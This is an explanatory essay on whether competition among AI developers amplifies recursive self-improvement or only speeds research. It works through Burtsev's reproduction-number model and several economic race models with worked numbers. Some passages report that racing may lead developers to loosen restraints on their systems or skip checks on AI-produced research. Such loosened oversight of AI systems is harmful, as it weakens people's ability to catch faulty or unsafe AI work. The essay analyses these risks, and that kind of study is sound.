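# Does competition between AI developers strengthen the feedback in AI research, or only speed it up?

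## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some count any contribution a model makes to improving models, while others reserve the term for a process that runs without people. Recursive self-improvement has not begun under the strict definition, but it has gone on for years under the loose one, since engineers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda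 or designs its own successor. They also found it unclear how much automating parts of AI research speeds up the whole.

A small case shows how one generation of AI models can help improve the next. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a program in which Google's Gemini language models propose computer code, automated tests score each proposal, and the best ones become starting points for further attempts. The program found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, a piece of arithmetic that Gemini depends on. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the program was a regular tool for improving the design of Google's next AI chips.

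A saving of one per cent is small. The loop plainly exists, but that does little to answer the question, which depends on whether the next Gemini, trained slightly sooner, produces a larger or smaller saving than the last one did.

The idea that such a loop might run away is much older than these systems. The statistician Irving John Good proposed it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966). He opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the central passage, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that the machine could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence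 explosion". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Even if a machine can design a better machine, the argument leaves open how much better the new one will be and how much harder the next step will be. If each improvement makes possible only a smaller one, there is no explosion.

### Speed and amplification

Suppose a company makes an improvement worth one unit of research ability, and this improvement lets it find another 0.8 of a unit in the next development cycle. The 0.8 yields 0.64 in the cycle after that, then 0.512, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units. The feedback multiplies the original gain by five, but the gain from each cycle shrinks toward zero.

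If each gain leads to another 1.2 times as large, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.728 and so on. The tenth cycle after the first adds about 6.2 units, and the total grows without limit.

Running the fading process twice as fast does not turn it into the growing one. Below are the totals accumulated from the single original improvement, with the growing process deliberately given a slow two-year cycle:

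| Years after the first gain | 0.8 per cycle, one-year cycles | 0.8 per cycle, half-year cycles | 1.2 per cycle, two-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.44 | 3.36 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 3.95 | 4.73 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 4.95 | 9.93 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 32.15 |

Halving the cycle time makes the process reach each total sooner, but the ceiling stays at 5. After four years, the fast process with shrinking gains is still ahead of the slow process with growing gains, so anyone judging by progress alone would wrongly pick the fast one as self-amplifying. If extra money doubled the staff and chips, and that raised the original gain from 1 unit to 2, the ceiling would rise to 10, but the gains would still shrink toward zero.

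The example follows one improvement, but a real company makes new ones all the time. A field at 0.8 therefore keeps advancing, possibly very quickly, as long as people work on it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a model around this distinction. The 0.8 or 1.2 corresponds to what Burtsev calls the reproduction number, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Recursive criticality is the point at which this number equals 1, where each gain produces just enough further research productivity to offset the growing difficulty. Research effort, meaning the people, computing power and money put into AI research, sets the baseline speed. In the simplest version of the model, it speeds up the feedback and the growing difficulty equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. A field's reproduction number can also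 be above 1 for a while and then fall back as the easier discoveries run out.

The loop's behavior also depends on its feedback delay and its operational closure. Feedback delay is the time before a gain in AI ability returns as greater research productivity in a successor system. The table varies it by changing the length of the cycle. Operational closure is the share of AI's potential contribution to research that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. If a model proposes a hundred good improvements and the engineers only have time to test ten, closure is low. A shorter delay makes existing amplification run faster, while higher closure raises the reproduction number.

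### What competition can change

Strategic competition means that companies or states choose how fast to develop AI partly based on what their rivals do or might do. It could affect the feedback loop in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they all look like faster progress from outside.

Internal feedback is the effect of a developer's AI gains on its own later research productivity, as when Gemini models shorten the training of Gemini. Transfer is the effect of one developer's gains on another's research productivity. It can happen through published papers, open models, shared tools, staff who change employers, or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Coupling is the strength of transfer across the network of developers.

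An effort response is the extra research effort a developer makes because a rival has advanced, whether or not any knowledge passes between them. A competitor that reads about Google's faster matrix multiplication and copies the method has received a transfer, while one that is alarmed by the announcement and orders more chips, without learning the method, has made an effort response.

Coupling matters because it can raise a group of developers' reproduction number above the threshold of 1 even when each developer's own number is below it. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each unit of gain at one also produces 0.4 units at the other in the next cycle. One unit at the first company then leads to 0.8 units there and 0.4 at its rival, or 1.2 in total, and to 1.44 a cycle later. Gains grow across the pair, although they would fade at either company alone. Burtsev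 calls the figure for the whole group, here 1.2, the network reproduction number. If the companies become more secretive and the 0.4 drops to 0.1, the network reproduction number falls to 0.9, and in this example doubling budgets does not bring it back above 1.

### Who competes

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts these three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are among the better known. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also compete at large scale in the United States.

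The Chinese models are some months behind. In July 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the estimated gap had been six to ten months. By late November, the worry in Beijing was that the gap would widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, described Chinese developers as at risk of trailing by up to nine months, under pressure from American export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

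The two governments are also competitors. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes President Trump as saying in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Governments can also alter the race between companies. Chip controls limit a rival's research effort, and measures against distillation limit transfer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a wider American lead before any slowdown how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, though the policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

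### The two positions

One position holds that racing strengthens the feedback. A company afraid of losing its place has a reason to hand more of its research to its models and to remove whatever keeps their work from being used in the next system. That would raise internal feedback, operational closure or both. Burtsev's paper allows for this, saying that competition may change how much of the research process developers delegate to advanced models, how quickly they build successors, and how readily improvements spread. Qian reports that people who want to widen the American lead expect to do so partly through recursive self-improvement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a more worrying version, in which an arms race or market competition encourages programmers to loosen restraints on their systems.

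Much of what people in the industry say is consistent with this position but doesn't establish it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also warns of a commercial race to the bottom. If his account of the speed-up is right, feedback has become stronger, but not necessarily because of rivalry. Better models might have strengthened it even if there were only one developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) remarks that being ahead "also accelerates the field". That could mean that rivals learn from the leader, which is transfer, or that they spend more to catch up, which is not.

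The other position is that competition mainly adds effort. Burtsev suggests that it can speed up research overall without a comparable increase in coupling. More chips and longer hours bring the next model sooner, but each gain contributes about as much to later gains as it did before. Competition may even weaken coupling, because a company that fears its rivals has good reason to stop publishing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy, though it focuses more on public debate about the risks than on the sharing of research.

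Developers can also compete through openness rather than secrecy. Chinese developers release open-weight models, which businesses can adapt cheaply and other researchers can use. Competition could therefore strengthen or weaken coupling, and its effect might differ between an American company guarding its methods and a Chinese one looking for users.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, is compatible with both positions. It describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow the acceleration from automated research. That pressure explains why nobody holds back, but nobody has directly measured whether it also makes each gain lead to a larger one. Burtsev notes that existing evidence does not separately identify the strength of the feedback, the closure or the hardening of the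 frontier.

Under either position, competition can shorten the time to both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means AI at roughly human level across most intellectual work, and ASI means AI far above that level. If competition strengthens feedback, later gains arrive faster, and in Burtsev's scenarios stronger feedback especially shortens the time between AGI and ASI. If it only adds effort, the same sequence of discoveries still comes sooner.

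*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much effort alone might matter. It presents an economic model of three competing companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the companies race, and 69 months when they follow a common rule, chosen to serve them jointly, on the share of computing power that goes to research. An AI model of a given capability raises research productivity by the same amount in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how much computing power the companies commit. Gan set the 18 months in advance and fitted the strength of the contest to match, so the figures are illustrative and not forecasts. But they show that the dates can shift by years even when a developer's feedback loop works in exactly the same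 way.

The feedback may matter less than either side supposes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is unclear whether recursive self-improvement plays a role in the passage from AGI to ASI, and points out that physical work such as manufacturing better chips cannot speed up without limit. Secrecy could also slow progress more than the extra effort speeds it up, in which case racing would delay both AGI and ASI.

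If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, coupling would presumably be at its strongest. But in Gan's model the companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead by hurrying and each would bear all the danger its research added.

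## Burtsev's model of competing developers

Burtsev measures AI's research ability by the lowest cost of completing each task in a fixed set to a given standard, with the prices of chips and labour held constant. The variable x is the average fall in those costs since the starting date, on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of every task halved, x would rise by about 0.69. Cheaper chips do not raise x by themselves, because the measure holds chip prices constant.

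The speed at which x rises is the product of three factors:

speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Research effort is r. The factor f(x) is the progress that a unit of direct work still yields, and it falls as x rises because the easier discoveries run out. The last factor, e^Φ, is the boost from AI's help with research. Φ depends on the value of x at a time τ earlier, where τ is the feedback delay. If AI gave no help, Φ would be 0 and the boost would be 1, so all progress would come from people's direct work.

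The reproduction number, R = χa/σ, combines three more quantities. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly direct work loses productivity as x rises. The recursive gain, a, is how quickly AI's help would grow with x if all of it reached the next system. The operational closure, χ, is the share of that help that does reach the next system.

Suppose σ is 2, a is 4 and χ is 0.6, and x rises by 0.1. The values in this example and the others below are invented, and the examples apply Burtsev's equations but do not appear in the paper. The harder frontier makes direct work 18% less productive, while AI's help makes research 27% more productive once the delay has passed. Research ends up about 4% faster than before the advance, and R is 0.6 × 4 / 2, or 1.2. If only 40% of AI's potential help survived (χ = 0.4), that help would raise productivity by 17%, research would end up about 4% slower than before,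 and R would be 0.8.

### Why effort drops out of the threshold

To find the threshold, Burtsev follows a small head start. Imagine that one lucky discovery puts a developer slightly further along than it would otherwise have been. If v is the current speed of progress, the head start changes at this rate:

− vσ × (head start now) + vχa × (head start a time τ ago)

A developer that is further along faces harder problems, which shrinks its head start. Its earlier head start also gives it better research tools, which enlarges the head start. Both effects are proportional to the developer's current speed, v. Doubling its effort doubles v and therefore both effects, so whichever effect was larger remains larger. The head start grows if χa exceeds σ and fades if it doesn't, regardless of effort.

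Effort cancels only if spending more leaves χ, a and σ alone.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, and higher capabilities speed up the discovery of better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of those two elasticities. For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, the loop's strength divided by the rate at which algorithmic discoveries get harder must exceed 1. The agreement makes it less likely that the threshold is a quirk of Burtsev's equation, although both models rest on the same basic idea that diminishing returns counteract feedback.

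### How quickly a head start grows

Effort does matter for how fast things happen once R is above 1. Near the threshold, a head start grows each year at a rate of approximately

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

With R = 1.2, a delay of half a year and vσ = 0.1 per year, the growth rate is 0.02/1.06, or about 0.019 per year. This vσ is close to the value at the start of Burtsev's runs (about 0.083). Doubling the effort raises vσ to 0.2 and the growth rate to 0.04/1.12, or about 0.036 per year. The growth rate slightly less than doubles because each gain still takes half a year to become useful.

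With more effort, the wait costs more. The approximation becomes less accurate far from the threshold, so the last three rows here use Burtsev's exact equation:

| vσ, per year | Growth rate of the head start, per year | Years for it to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.305 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.365 | 1.9 |

The last row is the ceiling, ln(R)/τ. Even with unlimited effort, a head start can grow by a factor of only 1.2 per half-year cycle. Burtsev notes that other limits, such as the difficulty of coordinating many parallel projects, may restrict growth before a field gets near the ceiling. A fixed delay restrains even much stronger feedback. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero.

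Releasing models more often therefore does almost nothing for amplification while research is slow compared with the release cycle, but it becomes the main factor once research is very fast. If competition pushed developers to cut the delay from six months to three, the ceiling would double to 0.73, but at vσ = 0.1 the growth rate would rise only from 0.0189 to 0.0194.

A field in the top row of the table is self-amplifying by definition, but its head starts take 37 years to double, so nobody would notice the amplification on a graph of its progress.

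### The path to AGI and ASI

To estimate dates, Burtsev sets today's ability at 0, AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. Direct work yields a quarter as much progress at the AGI level as it does today, and a twenty-fifth as much at the ASI level. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises steeply, reaching 0.88 at an ability of 0.2 and 0.99 at AGI. R therefore rises at first, as more of AI's help gets through, and later falls as progress at the frontier gets harder. A new paradigm could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

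In the model, AGI takes 24 years and ASI takes 96 without any help from AI. Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit two surveys of experts, whose median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2050 for AGI. The experts presumably expected AI to help somewhat with research. Burtsev treats their dates as the no-help case and then adds the help, which produces earlier dates than the surveys support. The calendar dates therefore deserve little weight, but comparisons between runs are still useful.

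Burtsev first varies only the recursive gain a, for a single developer. The years below are Burtsev's results, and the reproduction numbers follow from the paper's formula:

| Recursive gain a | R today | R at its peak | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 2.69 |
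| 15 | 3.75 | 5.28 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

Feedback matters a good deal even below the threshold. With a gain of 0.5, R never gets near 1, but ASI still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only from about x = 0.11 to x = 0.30. That period ends long before AGI, but the progress made during it is permanent.

Stronger feedback and greater effort affect these numbers differently. Doubling the gain from 3 to 6 shortens the time until AGI by about a third and the interval from AGI to ASI by more than three quarters. Raising effort by 20% instead, with the gain still at 3, would give roughly 10.9 years to AGI and 9.9 from AGI to ASI, shortening both periods by about a sixth. The ratio of the AGI-to-ASI interval to the time until AGI is therefore a fairly clean indicator of feedback, since it falls from 0.92 to 0.32 when the gain doubles but barely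 changes with extra effort.

### Several developers

Burtsev arranges the reproduction numbers for a group of developers in a matrix, K. Each row describes the feedback one developer receives. The diagonal entry is its internal feedback, and the other entries are the feedback it receives from each of the other developers. Burtsev divides every entry in the row by how fast that developer's own frontier hardens. The network reproduction number is the spectral radius of K, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is the factor by which the whole group's gains multiply from one cycle to the next once early fluctuations have settled.

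Two developers with internal feedback of 0.8, each passing 0.3 to the other, have a network reproduction number of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The matrix's second eigenvalue, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, describes the gap between them. If one developer pulls ahead, its lead halves every cycle, even while both speed up. Strong mutual transfer can therefore accelerate the whole field while preventing any developer from staying ahead for long.

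The transfer has to come back to the developer it started from, but it can do so through other developers. For example, three developers at 0.8, each passing 0.3 only to the next one around a ring, also reach 1.1.

In a simple example, a leader has internal feedback of 0.9 and a follower has 0.7. The follower learns from the leader at a strength of 0.5, and the leader learns nothing in return. The rows of K are (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.7), and the spectral radius is 0.9, the same as for the leader alone. If the leader also learns from the follower at a strength of 0.1, the spectral radius rises to about 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1.

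The next table shows the combined gain of both developers in later cycles, after the leader makes a single advance worth one unit:

| Cycle | No transfer | Follower learns from leader | Transfer in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.65 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 4.16 |

One-way transfer doesn't affect whether gains amplify in the long run, but it greatly increases total progress. Summed over all cycles, the leader's one unit produces 10 units with no transfer and almost 27 when the follower copies. The combined gain grows for the first four cycles because the follower is catching up, and then it stops growing. Someone watching the two companies during those cycles would probably conclude, mistakenly, that research across the field had become self-amplifying.

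With two developers, the result depends on the product of the flows between them, which here has to exceed (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03 for the pair to cross the threshold. Since the follower learns from the leader at a strength of 0.5, a return flow of just over 0.06 is enough. The leader could bring the pair back below the threshold by leaking less or by learning less from the follower, and the same proportional cut in either flow has the same effect. A developer that distils a rival's models and keeps its own discoveries secret speeds itself up without strengthening the loop, but publishing something the leader can use may push both developers over the threshold.

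Burtsev states the network result for the case with no delay. Delays do not affect the threshold for a single developer, and they should not affect it for a network either, since every transfer in the matrix is zero or positive. They do slow growth, and an advance that takes two years to pass between companies feeds back too rarely to speed it up much.

### The three scenarios

Burtsev applies the matrix to three networks of competing developers. In each, an effort multiplier scales research effort relative to the single-developer run with a gain of 3.

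In the closed scenario, a few laboratories improve their own models quickly and share little. The leading laboratory starts with internal feedback of 1.00, and the others start below 1. Weak exchange between them raises the network reproduction number only modestly. In the open scenario, three developers each have internal feedback below 1, but transfer between them is strong. Burtsev assigns them less effort than developers in the other scenarios. In the global scenario, rival blocs work harder, but advances spread slowly and unevenly between them. Each bloc's internal feedback is below 1, and transfer between the leading blocs raises the network reproduction number to about 1.15.

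| Scenario | Effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI | Ratio of the two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.30 | 10.40 | 6.13 | 0.59 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.50 | 9.75 | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 | 0.50 |

Each date is when the first developer reaches the milestone. AGI arrives earliest under global competition. Under the open ecosystem, AGI arrives about nine months later but ASI arrives sooner, after 12.58 years rather than 13.42, with only two thirds of the effort. Burtsev takes this as a sign that the structure of the research network matters as well as the amount of money in it.

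The growth equation makes it possible to separate the two. Effort multiplies the speed of everything, so a scenario with 1.2 times the effort is the same as a film played 1.2 times faster, apart from the delay, which stretches in proportion. Multiplying each scenario's times by its effort therefore gives an estimate of what would happen if all three worked equally hard:

| Scenario at equal effort | Equivalent delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
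|---|---|---|---|
| Open ecosystem | 0.4 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Closed laboratories | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 10.8 | 5.3 |

Global competition drops from first to last in the race to AGI, partly because of the stretched delay. With its original one-year delay, it would roughly tie with the closed laboratories. With either delay, its lead in Burtsev's results comes from the extra effort assumed there. That lead is also fragile, because if the open ecosystem had an effort multiplier of just under 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would tie with global competition for AGI and be further ahead for ASI.

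### Whether the conclusion follows

From these scenarios Burtsev concludes that competition can speed up research without a matching increase in coupling. This is correct as a claim about what is possible, but it hardly needs the simulations, because effort and the matrix K are separate inputs to the model and one can rise while the other stays fixed. The scenarios don't show that competition tends to work this way, which is the claim that matters for the real world. The model has no rule connecting rivalry to effort, closure or transfer, and Burtsev chose the values for each scenario by hand and describes them all as illustrative.

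Comparing the scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because effort, delay and the matrix all change from one to the next. All three scenarios are competitive, including the open one, so there is no cooperative case to compare them with. The single-developer run with a gain of 3, which reaches AGI in 12.90 years, is not a suitable substitute because its feedback has a different strength and structure. A proper test would run the same developers with and without rivalry and vary only what rivalry affects.

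The scenarios also don't show competition pushing a field across the threshold, since all three start above it. The closed laboratories do so because their leader is already at 1.00. Global competition has the most effort, 20% more than the closed laboratories, but it is a poor example of effort without feedback. At 1.15, it probably also has a higher network reproduction number than the closed laboratories, and its ratio of the two periods is lower.

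A more basic difficulty is that real spending may change the reproduction number. Burtsev acknowledges that closure may depend on the scale of the operation, because human review, experiments and secure computing can become bottlenecks as the volume of work rises. If the earlier developer with R = 1.2 and a closure of 0.6 doubles its effort and its reviewers can't keep up, closure might fall to 0.5, and R would then be exactly 1. The company would make faster progress than before but would no longer amplify its gains. Spending could also raise R. Burtsev points out that computing power can raise closure, strengthen the gain or shorten the cycle. If new chips let a developer at R = 0.9 test more of its models' ideas, and closure rose from 0.4 to 0.5 as a result, R would rise to 1.125.

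How developers spend the extra money therefore matters more than the amount. Handing more research to AI raises closure if the work is good, but a company in a hurry may skip checks, letting more bad work reach the next system. The paper's conclusion is about one channel. Burtsev also allows for changes in delegation, cycle length and transfer, which could weaken that conclusion.

Effort can also affect the dates through hardware, without involving R. In a separate exercise, Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the available power grows by 25% a year. With a single developer and a gain of 3, hardware doesn't delay ASI if the computing power available when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, but it does if the available power is only twice what AGI needs.

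The three competitive scenarios leave out this limit and move much faster. At 25% a year, computing power only about doubles during the open ecosystem's 2.82 years between AGI and ASI. The ecosystem would therefore need roughly fifty times the computing power required for AGI to be available already when AGI arrived. The closed laboratories would need more than twenty times. A race to build data centres would greatly reduce these multiples. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace the open ecosystem would need only three or four times the AGI requirement. So if Burtsev's figure of 100 is anywhere near right, spending on data centres could determine how long it takes to get from AGI to ASI, even though it doesn't change the reproduction number.

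Burtsev's result depends most on the assumption that effort, r, is set outside the model, so neither changes in x nor a rival's actions affect it. This makes it easier to separate speed from amplification, but developers choose how much to spend, partly based on how well AI is working. In Gan's model, where laboratories choose their own effort, full and immediate publication slows them far more than the one-fifth reduction that Burtsev assigns to the open ecosystem. If openness reduces effort that much, the open ecosystem would reach AGI last.

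Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that AI progress helps fund further research effort. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and those make the next AI more capable. As in Burtsev's network, acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1, but their matrix links algorithms, data and several uses of computing power instead of developers. Under their assumptions, this condition is met when the strengths of the research loop and the revenue loops add up to more than 1.

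Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6, which is about what their rough calibration implies (a one-point rise on a capability index raises research productivity by about 9%, and the threshold is 15%). If the loops through revenue add 0.5, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates on its own. Under Burtsev's definitions, the same developer would have a strength of 0.6 and rapidly growing effort, so it would be classified as fast but not self-amplifying. The two descriptions differ only in whether they count the money as part of the loop.

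Cunningham and colleagues hold that such loops are obviously already operating at individual AI firms, although they expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the research loop. They also point out that investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, finance most of the laboratories' spending. An impressive model can therefore attract investment for chips well before it earns any revenue.

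Effort therefore cancels only when it does not depend on AI progress. A government grant of fixed size, or a fortune that a founder would have spent anyway, speeds up research without changing the threshold. Money that arrives because AI has improved is feedback, and it belongs in the reproduction number. So does money that a developer spends because its rival's AI has improved. In Burtsev's matrix, that response would appear in the same entry as a transfer of knowledge, even if the two companies never learned anything from each other.

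## Race models in which a rival's progress raises effort

Economists have long modelled how companies choose their research effort in a race, usually for a patent. In the simplest of these models, competition makes the race end sooner even though there is no feedback.

Suppose each developer has a fixed chance of success per year, regardless of its past work. Two developers with a yearly rate of 0.10 each have a combined rate of 0.20, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.20 = 5 years, compared with 10 years for one developer alone. If a third developer enters and the added competition makes all three work harder, raising their rates to 0.12 each, the combined rate is 0.36 and the expected wait falls to about 2.8 years. Most of that reduction comes from the entrant, since three developers at 0.10 would have an expected wait of 3.3 years.

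Competition nearly halves the wait in this race, even though research never becomes more productive and no gain leads to another. In Burtsev's terms, the reproduction number is zero throughout.

Adding the rates assumes that the developers' chances are independent. If all three are trying the same idea, they will probably fail together, and the third adds little. The sum also assumes that the third developer brings its own staff and chips. If three developers split the resources of the original two, and the rate of success is proportional to resources, each has a rate of 0.067 and the wait is still 5 years.

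### Leaders and followers

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a race between two firms that can change their effort as it goes on. The race has two stages, because neither firm could be ahead if a single lucky success decided it. In the model, the leader always does more research than the follower, so the follower tends to fall further behind. If the follower catches up, both firms intensify their efforts.

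A worked example with invented numbers shows the pattern. The prize is worth 1, the firms discount the future at 5% a year, and a firm that wants a yearly success rate of h in its current stage has to spend 2.5h² a year. If each firm chooses its best effort given the other's, the rates are:

| Position | Leader's yearly rate | Follower's yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level, both with two stages to go | 0.066 | 0.066 |
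| One firm a stage ahead | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| Level, both with one stage to go | 0.146 | 0.146 |

When one firm pulls ahead, the other cuts its rate by more than a quarter because it is less likely to win. When the follower draws level, the leader raises its rate by about a third and the follower triples its own. A rival's progress therefore raises a firm's effort when the rival is catching up and lowers it when the rival is pulling ahead.

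The follower stays in the race because it could catch up through luck. In a model by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) in which work always produces progress, the slightest lead can make the other firm give up at once.

Falling behind probably discourages AI developers less than it does these firms, though the race models can't be used to estimate how much less. Only one firm can win a patent, but a developer with the second-best AI model can still sell it. Investors may also keep funding a developer even when it is so far behind that a firm in the race models would give up.

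### Speed at the expense of safety

In the simplest race, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers changed nothing. It does have an effect in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays arrival. With more firms, a larger part of the same pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

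A much simpler model than theirs, again with invented numbers, reproduces the logic. Developers share a pool of resources equally, and each spends a fraction a of its share on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. If it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability a. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives every developer a payoff of −1, whoever caused it. If the whole pool went to speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 1 per year.

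When n developers each choose their best split given the others', a = (n − 1)/(3n − 1):

| Developers | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected wait, years | Expected value to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | 3.5 | −0.14 |

A developer that cuts safety bears the consequences only if it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals. More rivals also give it more to gain from speed, because a larger part of the prize would otherwise go to someone else. Both effects lead developers to put a larger share of their resources into speed.

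In the last column, the expected payoff from racing turns negative once there are more than three developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in their own model. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the four-developer row, a developer that quit while the others carried on would lower its expected payoff from −0.09 to −0.27.

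*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment timing. For some parameter values, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, presumably because firms put some of the increase into speed. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical market size, because firms can then invest more in safety as well as speed. Above that size, it increases the risk. A limit on computing power would delay AGI in both cases, but it could make AGI more dangerous in a market with few developers.

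If one company can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris, and all of them can end up better off. The simple model gives the same result. Suppose one of two developers commits to spending 10% on speed instead of 20%. The other is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from causing a catastrophe and less to gain from extra speed. Its best response is to cut its share from 20% to 15.5%. The expected wait rises from 5 to 7.8 years, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 13%. The expected value rises from 0.20 to 0.22 for the developer that committed and to 0.38 for its rival.

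The commitment has to be credible because, once the rival has slowed down, the first developer could raise its own expected value to 0.27 by secretly going back up to 18%.

Rivals don't always respond this way. In Gan's model, each lab has a stake that it keeps whoever wins, plus a chance at a prize. If one lab slows slightly, the others slow down only when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With four, the prize has to be more than eight times the stake, and if it is less than that, the others speed up. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize of exactly three times the stake, so when one lab slows slightly, the others don't change their speed.

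A large cut does have a limited effect in that example. When one lab reduces research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The resulting reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if the same limit applied to all three.

### Knowing where the rival stands

A developer can respond to a rival's progress only if it knows about it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much this knowledge matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners on safety. Enmity, between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds another team's success.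 At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everybody's | 42% |

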